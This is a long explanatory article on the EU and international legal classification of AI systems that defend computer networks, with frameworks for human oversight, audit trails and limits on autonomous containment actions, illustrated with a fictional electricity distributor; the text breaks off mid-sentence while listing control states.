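# Certification, audit trails and human oversight for AI systems that defend computer networks

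## What AI security systems do and what is asked of them

An AI security system is software that uses artificial intelligence to detect, investigate or respond to attacks on computers and networks. Some of these systems only advise the people who defend a network, while others act on it directly by isolating a computer, revoking an account or blocking traffic, sometimes before anyone has looked at the case. Organisations adopt them because a network produces far more records than people can read, and because intruders can move faster than people can discuss what to do. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a framework for governing such systems, describes defenders as beginning to delegate detection and response to software, though fully unattended defence is not yet common practice.

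An AI security system that can disconnect things is high-risk in the ordinary sense that its mistakes can do serious harm. (The EU's AI Act gives "high-risk" a narrower legal meaning.) People who depend on the system therefore want certification, to assure them before it goes live that it is fit for the job. They want an audit trail, meaning records from which an outsider can reconstruct events after something goes wrong. They also want human oversight, so that somebody can stop the system.

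A fictional electricity distributor illustrates these demands. It has 6,000 computers and three security analysts on each shift. Its AI security system proposes 120 containment actions (steps that limit an attack, such as isolating a computer) on an ordinary day, and 60 within ten minutes during an attack. An analyst needs six minutes to review each one. Reviewing an ordinary day's proposals takes 12 hours of analyst time, which is feasible for a centre staffed round the clock. Reviewing the 60 proposals made during an attack takes six hours of analyst time, or two hours if all three analysts do nothing else.

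### From the first alert to the end of containment

Suppose a clerk in the distributor's billing office types a password into a forged login page. That evening an intruder signs in with it from an unfamiliar laptop and opens a shared folder the clerk never uses. The intruder then starts a program on the clerk's office computer that nobody has run on the network before, and each of these steps leaves a record.

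Much of the vocabulary used here comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security law or policy.

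Detection software sifts the events for signs of incidents. Some of it matches events against known attack patterns, and some learns what is normal for each person and device and flags departures. A further stage adds up weak signals that concern the same account or machine. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a 200-person network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. About 422,500 events a day set off 4,732 detector signals, which the software merged into 85 alerts. In the clerk's case, no sign proves much alone, since the clerk may have bought a new laptop, but together the signs cross the threshold for an alert.

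The alert goes to the distributor's security operations centre, the team and tools that watch its systems for attacks and respond to them. An analyst then performs triage, deciding whether the alert reflects a real intrusion and how urgent it is. Analysts who face too many alerts can investigate only some of them, and they miss genuine incidents. This problem is called alert fatigue, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gives it as a reason to automate the work.

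Much of triage is clerical. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where two of the researchers worked regular shifts as analysts. For a typical alert, an analyst looks up a suspicious outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and traces that machine's network address to a device and then to a person. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting, and only a small fraction of the time making the final judgement.

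Lookups of this sort, where each query depends on the last answer, suit an AI agent built on a language model, so the researchers built one. It searched the same sources through read-only tools, so it could not change any system, and it drafted a report for the analyst to file. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets. They kept some or all of its text on 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 72, and on 34 they replaced its recommended action with a recommendation to do nothing. Local knowledge explains part of the gap. The agent repeatedly hesitated over a tunnelling service, which lets people reach their own computers from outside, but the analysts knew that students routinely set up such tunnels. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and nobody independently checked who was right, so these figures measure acceptance rather than accuracy. They suggest that gathering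 evidence is easier to delegate than making the decision.

If the analyst or the system concludes that an intruder controls the clerk's account, the response begins. Many organisations keep playbooks, which are prepared sequences of steps that a person or a machine can carry out. The distributor's playbook for a stolen account might be to end the account's open sessions, suspend the account, isolate the computer and telephone the clerk's manager. The first three steps are containment actions, which keep the incident from spreading. NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security products perform some containment automatically, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network. It also recommends that staff remain able to select and perform containment by hand.

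Commercial products already contain attacks automatically. Microsoft says that Defender for Business uses AI models and, as soon as it detects a human-operated attack on a device, contains the device and the user accounts on it. The automatic actions Microsoft lists for its wider Defender range include blocking all communication to and from a device and suspending a compromised account. In one attack Microsoft describes, the intruders had been active for about half an hour when they used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines over the network. The product had already contained that account, and the machines it protected were not encrypted. Microsoft is describing its own product, but the example shows how early containment can keep an attack from spreading.

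Containment gives staff time to delete the intruder's programs, close the way in and restore what the attack damaged. NIST recommends considering how long a containment measure will last when choosing one. Some should last hours, some a couple of weeks, and a few become permanent. Microsoft tells staff who use its Defender products that they can release a device or re-enable an account after they have mitigated the risk and completed the investigation. Until somebody does so, the billing clerk cannot work. That does the distributor little harm, but isolating some of its other computers would do a lot.

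### Missed attacks and false actions

An AI security system can miss an attack, or it can take a false action, meaning that it acts to contain legitimate activity. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) states that first-level triage must minimise missed attacks and unnecessary escalations at the same time, and finds that existing automation has not reliably done so.

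Canale measured both errors. Two Google language models, placed after the detectors to decide which alerts analysts should see, closed about 90% of the false alarms. They also closed so many genuine alerts that analysts received none for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks. A fuller version avoided much of this loss by using fixed rules to send the most serious alerts straight to analysts and leaving only the rest to the stronger model. That model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision, but it missed 4 of 23 on new simulated networks.

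Canale also let a model's verdicts trigger containment. The median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert and 8.9 minutes with automatic containment, which also cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6. But automatic containment contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, because the model had dismissed real attacks as benign. The two medians therefore describe different sets of attacks, which makes the gain in speed less certain. The automatic system also took 16 actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity, such as isolating an engineer during an incident. At that rate, 15 of the distributor's 120 daily actions would be against legitimate activity. The real share could well be higher, since the simulated network suffers dozens of attacks a day, more than an ordinary company does.

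Legitimate activity that resembles an attack is common. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in one access-control system for Amazon's cloud, staff travelling abroad caused about 38% of false positives, automated software deployment 31%, and administrators doing maintenance after hours 21%. Giving the system advance notice of trips and maintenance, and scoring deployment accounts separately, cut the false-positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%.

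A false action does harm because it works as designed. Isolation cuts off a healthy server as completely as an infected one, and everyone who relies on the server loses access to it. In a hypothetical case from Kang and colleagues, a system detects a mass renaming of files on a critical application server, mistakes it for ransomware (malware that encrypts files for extortion) and isolates the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use.

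Something comparable happened in April 2025, when administrators at many organisations found legitimate users locked out of Microsoft Entra ID, a service that manages logins. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reported that Microsoft had inadvertently generated false alerts about compromised credentials, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* that the company blamed internal errors in logging tokens. Whether an AI model played any part is unclear. The users lost their accounts either way. (The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a different kind of failure, a faulty update rather than a false action.)

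Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a damaging response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests on a practice network where the simulated attacker mostly took over the root account, the administrator account a machine depends on. Removing that account broke the machine. Other defensive actions never ran because event queues were full, though the researchers had assumed every action would succeed.

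Sometimes the right response is to leave a compromised system running. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026), a paper on naval and aeronautical systems, gives the example of an important radar that should stay on although an attacker has probably compromised it. The distributor's equivalent is the server that control-room staff use to watch the grid. Isolating it would not in itself cut anyone's power, but the staff would lose their view of the grid during an attack.

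### Three questions about one action

For the isolation of that control-room server, the first question is whether the system was fit to deploy. An assessor answers this through certification, by comparing evidence about the system's design and behaviour with stated requirements. Because certification takes place before the system enters service, it can establish only what the system is likely to do under the conditions the assessor considered.

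An investigator uses the audit trail to find out what the system did that night and why. The trail needs to record which events the system received, which version of the software evaluated them, what commands the system issued and under whose authority.

Human oversight concerns who could have stopped an action the system took. A person named on an organisation chart could have done so only if they knew about the action, understood it, and had the authority, means and time to block or reverse it.

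Meeting one requirement does not make up for failing another. In Kang and colleagues' imaginary audit of their migration case, the records are complete, a person could have intervened in time and staff had rehearsed the recovery. The system still acted outside its authorised limits, which had not taken the migration into account. In their second case, clocks drift after maintenance and cause a burst of failed logins. The system mistakes these for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation, and a person hears of it only afterwards. A perfect log would help investigators but would not have prevented the revocations.

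### How much the person decides

"Human oversight" can describe quite different arrangements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) attributes most disputes about the term to confusion between the first two modes below. The examples are Ghanem's.

| Mode | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval ("in the loop") | Prepares an action and waits | Agrees or refuses before each action | Isolating a production computer that has no tested automatic restoration |
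| Supervised automation ("on the loop") | Acts within limits that a person set beforehand | Watches, and can override or stop it | Blocking a source of traffic, with automatic expiry |
| Unsupervised action ("out of the loop") | Acts | Learns of it afterwards or not at all | Sorting alerts and removing duplicates |

A system that can only advise, like the one at the university, falls below all of these.

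For the distributor, per-action approval produces the two-hour queue. Supervised automation removes the queue, but three analysts must then watch 60 actions during the ten-minute attack, one every ten seconds, and it is doubtful how much they can supervise at that rate. Neither mode suits everything the system does, so a specification should assign a mode to each kind of action. A general label such as the "medium" level of autonomy in Finner and colleagues is little help here, because it lets the system take some actions freely and requires approval for others.

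Ghanem also distinguishes three human roles. The operator approves or performs individual actions. The supervisor tunes the limits, watches the automation and can halt it. The accountable owner, who ranks above both, decides which actions the organisation may automate, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. At the distributor, these might be an analyst, the head of the security operations centre and a named executive. Ghanem wants the owner to be independent of the team that builds or runs the AI models.

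### The parties

The provider supplies the AI security system, and the deployer, here the distributor, uses it. An assessor examines the system against requirements and may work for the provider or for an outside body. A regulator is a public authority that enforces the rules and can demand evidence after a failure. Kang and colleagues add cloud and identity providers, whose records an investigator may need, and insurers.

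Many deployers also hire a managed security firm, which runs some or all of the security operations centre under contract. Such a firm may notice an attack sooner than its customer would, because it sees events across many customers. It also holds privileged access to their systems, so an intruder or a dishonest employee inside the firm could misuse that access. NIST advises that the contract define who has authority to act on the customer's behalf and what the firm may not do alone, such as immediately deactivating a service. An organisation's leadership may reserve for itself decisions about shutting down critical services.

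Suppose the distributor hires such a firm for the night shift, and at three in the morning the system isolates the control-room server. The firm's analyst sees the action on a screen, but only the distributor's manager, who is asleep, has the authority to reverse it. Only the provider's engineers know why the model chose it. Unless the contract lets the analyst reverse the action, the server stays isolated until someone wakes the manager.

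## Deciding which legal rules apply

The EU has no law written specifically for AI security systems, so the distributor has to work out which of the more general laws reach the system it wants to buy. The answer depends on the system's purpose, the organisation that uses it, the equipment it can affect and the date on which the supplier first sold it. It is easiest to take the questions in this order:

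1. Is the software an AI system in the legal sense?
2. What does the provider say it is for?
3. Is it a safety component of critical infrastructure, at an operator that the state has designated as critical?
4. Is it part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, whose safety EU law already regulates?
5. From what date do the duties apply to it?
6. Which class does it fall into under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products?

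The first five questions concern the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. If the answer to question 3 or 4 is yes, the system is "high-risk" under the Act, and its provider must meet requirements that include logging and human oversight. If both answers are no, the Act imposes few requirements, but the distributor still has its ordinary duties as an electricity company, such as managing cyber risks and reporting serious incidents under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

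The main guidance on these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they will probably still matter a good deal in practice. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, expects enforcement authorities to start from them, so a company that departs from them should keep a written record of its reasons. The guide also reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and in early September the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page still referred readers to the draft. The examples below could therefore change, and anyone classifying a system should check for the final text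 first.

### What the system is and what its provider sells it for

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A model that has learned what is normal for each clerk is an AI system, but a playbook that suspends any account after ten failed logins probably is not, because it only carries out a rule that a person wrote. A provider cannot avoid the Act's rules by selling the detecting model and the responding model as separate products, because the European Commission would assess AI systems that work together for one purpose as a single system. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that act in linked steps.

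Classification then depends mainly on the intended purpose, meaning the use described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, taken together. A vendor might advertise its product as protection for a whole utility "from the billing office to the substation" but exclude grid control in its terms of service. The European Commission considers such an exclusion insufficient on its own when the rest of the provider's presentation promotes the excluded use.

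Adding a human does not change the purpose either. In the Commission's view, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if an analyst approves every action, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A specification that reads "not high-risk, since a person is in the loop" mistakes this requirement for an exemption.

### What counts as a safety component

Questions 3 and 4 both use the term "safety component". The Act originally defined this as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It did not define "safety function", and legislators came to think the definition was so vague that it would cover too many systems. They narrowed it through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July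 2026.

A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new paragraph in Article 6, on classification, also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

The amendment narrows the definition less than it first appears to. Two months earlier, the Commission's draft had already given "safety function" much the same meaning. The amendment also kept the other half of the definition, which depends on what happens when a component fails. Article 6 now states that an AI system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety is a safety component, despite the exclusion for automation and convenience. Neither the amended definition nor the new paragraphs mention cybersecurity,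 and the exemption that security vendors rely on comes from elsewhere.

### The critical-infrastructure category

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. It gives water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres as examples, and adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles,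 but recitals cannot override the articles.

The European Commission builds on this in paragraphs 180 to 192 of the draft. A system is a safety component of critical infrastructure only if it directly protects physical integrity by performing one of six functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm;
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection whose neglect may directly lead to such harm;
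- preventing physical harm;
- controlling or limiting it;
- mitigating its consequences, for instance by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

Systems that only inform, organise or optimise are excluded, as are those that serve solely for cybersecurity. The Commission's examples of cybersecurity systems include an AI honeypot, a decoy set up to attract intruders, that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. Other examples are systems that engage attackers to learn their methods, help detect unauthorised access, or spot suspicious email addresses and stolen data. Its examples for the electricity sector include a system that monitors traffic on a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions.

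The honeypot is the most relevant example here because it acts without waiting for a person, yet the Commission still places it outside the high-risk category. Automatic action alone is evidently not enough to make a security tool high-risk. But a honeypot is unusually harmless. Legitimate users have no reason to access a decoy, so neutralising activity there seldom interrupts real work, whereas the distributor's system would isolate machines that people depend on.

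To count a system in this category, the Commission would also require that a member state has identified the operator using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* concludes that the same AI system is out of scope when used by an operator without that designation.

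This is awkward for providers, who must classify a product before they sell it and may not know which customers are critical entities. According to the Commission, nobody needs to disclose the designation. A provider can meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its procurement documents without explaining why. In what follows, the distributor is a critical entity.

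### Security components inside regulated products

Question 4 covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant laws, on products such as lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and vehicles. Two conditions must both hold. The AI system must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, and the product must be one that the relevant law requires to undergo third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. (A maker's option to assess itself by following official standards does not remove the classification.)

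The exemption for cybersecurity does not apply to this route. The European Commission writes in paragraph 38 of the draft that safety components could include AI components for cybersecurity if their failure could endanger the health and safety of persons or property. It adds in a footnote that recital 55 excludes such components only for critical infrastructure.

A networked infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a hospital patient, might have a built-in AI component that blocks suspicious commands. If a nurse changes the dose from an unfamiliar terminal, the component could mistake the command for an attack and leave the patient on the old dose. The Commission counts false positives, false negatives, delays and loss of availability as malfunctions. It requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm, and it counts preventing a protective response as endangerment, but not purely financial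 loss, reputational harm or minor degradation of service. On that reading, the pump's security component is a safety component, even though its maker intended it only to keep intruders out.

Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document went further, treating AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected radio equipment as high-risk even where makers could assess their own products. The 2026 amendments make that position harder to defend. Under Article 6, a product's need for outside assessment no longer counts if it arises solely from risks other than those to health and safety, mainly risks involving radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference. A wireless router whose security component protects only data should therefore usually fall outside the high-risk category.

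The amendments also moved machinery to a separate part of Annex I. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk, but its maker will mostly follow requirements that the Commission must write into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Software that monitors the distributor's network from a server is not normally a component of any Annex I product, so this route rarely applies to it. The route could apply if a manufacturer built the same software into equipment that Annex I covers.

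### The distributor's system in three versions

The most cautious version of the system watches the distributor's networks, flags suspicious activity and leaves every response to the analysts. This version matches the Commission's example of grid-network monitoring almost exactly, and it is not high-risk.

The classification becomes less clear if the vendor adds a feature that looks for anomalies in the grid's own operating data, since the product then no longer serves cybersecurity alone. The draft gives two examples that are hard to tell apart. Detecting anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not when it flags them for a human operator to check, because it then merely enriches the operator's decision. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports a warning from the Centre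 for Democracy and Technology Europe, an advocacy group, that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application.

**It isolates office computers.** This version is not high-risk either. The system now acts automatically, but only on machines such as the billing clerk's. It still serves only cybersecurity, and the honeypot example suggests that acting automatically does not change that. If it isolates a computer by mistake, the company loses working hours and perhaps some money, which is not endangerment as the Commission describes it.

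That conclusion depends on what counts as an office computer. The control-room server may run an ordinary operating system, so a list of office computers compiled by operating system or network address could easily include it. If losing the server leaves staff unable to see the state of the grid, they may not act in time to protect it. The distributor can claim the easy classification only if it knows which machines the system can reach and keeps that server off the list.

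**The system can cut off equipment that controls the grid.** It might be allowed to block commands to remotely operated substation switches, because an intruder who reached them could black out a town. The law is unclear in this case, and there are credible arguments on both sides.

The argument for leaving the system outside the high-risk category starts from its purpose, which is to stop intruders. Recital 55 exempts components intended solely for cybersecurity, regardless of what they can disconnect. Annex III also speaks of systems "intended to be used" as safety components, which suggests that classification depends on intended use. The Commission's six functions all describe what a system is for, not what happens when it fails. Paragraph 185 of the draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and an intruder is a third party. The Commission would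 also take account of backup systems. If protective relays in the substation disconnect a faulty line without any outside command, a wrongly blocked command is less dangerous.

However, the Commission exempts grid-network monitoring partly because it operates independently of the systems that directly control the physical grid, and a tool that can block those systems' commands does not operate independently of them. The Commission also says that a cybersecurity system "without a direct safety role" cannot be a safety component, which leaves open how to classify a security tool that has such a role. Preventing an attacker from operating switches protects people and equipment as well as data. The exclusion for damage by third parties is also hard to reconcile with another of the draft's examples, in which cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure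 are high-risk even though they too protect against third parties.

The Act's own wording is the most serious difficulty for the exemption. Article 3(14) still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and Article 6 now provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". Neither makes an exception for cybersecurity or for critical infrastructure. The exemption is in a recital, which cannot contradict an article. If a wrong block could realistically put people at risk, the better reading is probably that this version is high-risk, though a court might well prefer the recital as the more specific guide to what legislators meant.

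The distributor should act before a court settles the point. It can ask the national authority or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, as the draft suggests in cases of doubt, or it can write the high-risk requirements into the purchase contract. It can also remove the doubt by denying the system any access to grid control.

An electricity distributor should be especially careful about extending a product's reach on its own initiative. Under Article 25, a customer who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then normally hand over documentation and explain known limitations and failure modes. That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. A distributor that connected an office-security product to its substations despite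 such a restriction could become legally responsible for a model it could not examine.

### Whether security tools should be exempt

The best reason for the exemption is that defenders need to move quickly. High-risk systems must be assessed before sale, and a significant design change can require a new assessment. Attackers constantly change their methods, so a provider that delayed improving its detection model to avoid another assessment would leave its customers less protected. Most security tools also couldn't realistically injure anyone. Recital 55 describes the category as a response to large-scale threats to life and health, and a filter that quarantines suspicious email poses nothing close to that risk.

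But the exemption depends on a tool's purpose, and a tool with a good purpose can still disconnect a machine by mistake during containment. For regulated products, the Commission accepts that a security component can be a safety component because of how it might fail. It is hard to see why the same component would be harmless in a power grid. Exempting the tool also removes the Act's requirements on logging and oversight, which are among the things an operator would most want from software that can interrupt its control systems.

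These arguments mostly concern different tools. The case for exemption is convincing for systems that alert, filter email or isolate ordinary office machines, which make up most of the market, but weak for systems that can interfere with physical equipment. A rule could exempt security tools unless their actions, correct or mistaken, could foreseeably affect the control of physical processes. This would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the uncertainty. The final guidelines could move partway towards such a rule by adding an example of a security tool that can block grid commands.

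### When the duties begin

The amendments postponed the start of high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, they postponed it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the official technical standards that a provider can follow to be presumed compliant. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest.

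The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. (The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, which the amendments replaced.) A system qualifies for this exemption if the provider first lawfully put a unit of that type and model on the EU market before the cut-off. If the distributor's vendor began selling in 2026, the distributor could buy the unchanged product in 2029 and the exemption would still apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

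Security software could easily lose this reprieve because it rarely stays unchanged for long. Replacing the model that decides which alerts are genuine might count as a significant change of design. Giving an alerting product the power to block grid commands very probably would. A distributor that relies on the reprieve should have the vendor state in writing when it first sold that model of the product and what it has changed since.

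### The Cyber Resilience Act

A security product that falls outside the high-risk category still has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847. This law covers hardware and software that connect to devices or networks, whether or not they contain AI. It requires manufacturers to design products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the law's other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

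Far from exempting security tools, the Cyber Resilience Act singles them out, because an intruder who takes over a security product gains privileged access to everything it protects. It divides "important" products into two classes:

| Class | Security products it includes | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Important, class I | Antivirus and other anti-malware software; security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect and analyse security records; password managers; identity management systems | Needed unless the maker fully applies recognised standards or an accepted certification scheme |
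| Important, class II | Firewalls; intrusion detection and prevention systems | Needed |

The class depends on the product's core function. If the distributor's system mainly collects records and ranks alerts, it looks like a SIEM system and belongs in class I, but if it mainly detects and blocks intrusions, it belongs in class II. An AI agent that only reads alerts from other products and drafts reports may fit neither description. A larger product does not count as a firewall just because it includes one. Software that a vendor offers purely as an online service can fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, unless the service forms part of a product that the vendor also supplies. Since many AI security systems run largely in the vendor's cloud, the distributor needs to ask whether it is buying only a service or a product that includes one.

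The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act overlap when an AI security system is also high-risk. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the 2026 amendments that such a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act.

That concession covers only resistance to attack. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act gives some assurance that an intruder will find it hard to take over the system, but much less that the system will tell a data migration from ransomware. For the distributor's first two versions, EU law requires fairly close scrutiny of the product's security but largely leaves the buyer to assess the quality of its decisions.

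### Outside the EU

**Colorado's** 2024 AI law concerns "consequential decisions" about people, in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. Its definition of a high-risk system excludes cybersecurity, anti-malware and firewall technology, unless the technology makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it. Isolating a clerk's computer would not meet that test, but scoring the clerk as a likely insider threat might, if the employer then dismissed the clerk because of the score. (The EU's Annex III raises a similar issue, since it has a separate category for AI that monitors and evaluates workers.) Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and then took up a rewrite, so a company should check the statute now in force before relying on the 2024 wording.

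**The US Defense Department** covers autonomy in weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force and sets up a senior review for certain autonomous weapons. It expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so military software that defends a network needs no approval under it, although other military rules on cyber operations and AI still apply. The directive also doesn't apply to civilian companies, so it doesn't support a vendor's claim that a security product has sound oversight.

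**South Korea** comes closest to the EU's approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in areas the law lists, including energy supply. The law exempts AI that serves only national defence or security, but it has no general exemption for civilian cybersecurity tools. A Korean distributor would have to consider what effect its system could have, so the version that can cut off grid equipment is much more likely to count as high-impact than the one that only alerts. An operator in doubt can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide.

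**China** regulates the security product rather than its use of AI. Under the Cybersecurity Law, a qualified body must certify or test specialised security products on an official list before suppliers may sell them. The list includes firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems, and antivirus products. Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the law controls products more closely because they are security tools, and the obligation falls on the supplier wherever the customer intends to install the product.

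## Setting limits on what the system may do alone

For most AI security systems, the law leaves the buyer to decide what the software may do without human approval. Ghanem wants an accountable person to make that decision in advance by writing an action envelope, the set of actions, targets and conditions within which the system may act at machine speed. People would audit those actions afterwards. The system would need approval for any action outside the envelope, and could not take the action if there was no time to get approval.

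Waiting for approval can let an attack do more damage. In a case that Microsoft describes, its Defender software isolated a customer's workstation 128 seconds after first detecting malicious activity on it. An analyst at the distributor takes six minutes to review a proposal, and a review of that length would have left the workstation connected for several minutes longer. Ghanem expects organisations to drop approval steps that are slower than the attacks they face.

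The system should be allowed to take an action alone if the organisation can reverse it within a tolerable time. If the system wrongly suspends a billing clerk's account, the clerk loses an hour's work, but a mailbox it wrongly deletes may be impossible to recover. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a similar finding by the researchers Knack and Burke that irreversible actions by autonomous defences need explicit authorisation boundaries.

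The test has to cover an action's consequences as well as the technical change. Software can reconnect the control-room server in seconds, but that does not undo whatever happened on the grid while staff could not see it. Whether a command passes the test can therefore depend on the machine it affects.

### Five criteria and five levels

Ghanem uses five properties of an action to decide how far an organisation may automate it:

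- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it. Ghanem gives this the most weight.
- Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. It is high when the review would take longer than the time available.
- Verifiability is whether a check independent of the acting model can confirm that the action is right. A fixed rule or a formal proof counts for more than a second AI model, which may share the first one's blind spots.
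- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker can shape the information behind the decision, or whether the action alters the defences themselves, such as the thresholds for detecting an attack.

These properties set the highest level of autonomy that an action may have.

| Level | Arrangement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | A person acts, perhaps with information from the system | None |
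| 1, advisory | The system proposes; a person decides and acts | The ceiling when verifiability is low and either consequence or exposure is high |
| 2, approved autonomy | Per-action approval | High consequence or low reversibility, with enough time for an informed review |
| 3, bounded autonomy | Supervised automation within the envelope | Reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for review; or missing just one condition for level 4 |
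| 4, full autonomy | Unsupervised action | Fast automatic reversal, low consequence, high verifiability and low exposure |

Some decisions stay with people whatever the criteria suggest. They include changing the envelope, retraining or replacing a model, and disabling a security control.

The conditions can conflict, and Ghanem does not state which prevails. Isolating an office computer is reversible and urgent, which points to level 3. But an attacker can shape the evidence for isolating it, and the organisation often cannot independently confirm in time that the computer is compromised, which points to level 1. Ghanem gives reversibility more weight in the examples, where isolating a production computer is a level 3 action if the organisation has tested automatic restoration and a level 2 action if it has not. Read literally, the conditions for level 3 also allow an urgent action that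 is verifiable but irreversible, which contradicts the reversibility test. A cautious specification would require every level 3 action to be reversible.

Ghanem developed the framework for software and warns that physical systems, where people often cannot undo an action, need separate treatment. The distributor can use the framework for the billing office with some confidence, but should be much more careful with the grid.

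### The envelope as a set of combinations

Kang and colleagues give the envelope a mathematical form. They borrow the term "operational design domain" (ODD) from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself, and define a security version:

$$\mathrm{ODD}_{sec} \subseteq \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{T} \times \mathcal{D} \times \mathcal{P}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of asset classes, such as office computers, servers and accounts. $\mathcal{T}$ contains time windows, such as normal operation and maintenance, and $\mathcal{D}$ contains levels of data sensitivity. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of defensive responses, from observing and alerting to isolating a machine or revoking credentials. The multiplication signs mean every combination of one member from each set, and $\subseteq$ means that the envelope is a subset of those combinations, namely the ones the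 organisation permits. With five asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and six responses, there are 270 combinations to choose from.

A list of permitted responses is therefore not enough; the envelope must also specify the machines and conditions for which each response is permitted. For example, the system might be allowed to isolate an office computer at any hour and a billing server except during a migration, but never the control-room server.

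Kang and colleagues add an extension rule for emergencies, written $\Phi(\omega, c)$. Here $\omega$ is a combination, $c$ is the observable context, such as the severity of the incident, and $\Phi$ determines whether that context justifies permitting the combination for a time. In their example, a severe sign of ransomware, together with fresh evidence that the relevant systems are trustworthy, temporarily permits the isolation of a production machine that the ordinary envelope protects. (Their formula applies the rule only to combinations already inside the envelope, but the example makes sense only if it can add others.)

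The system also has a current control state, which can be one of four:

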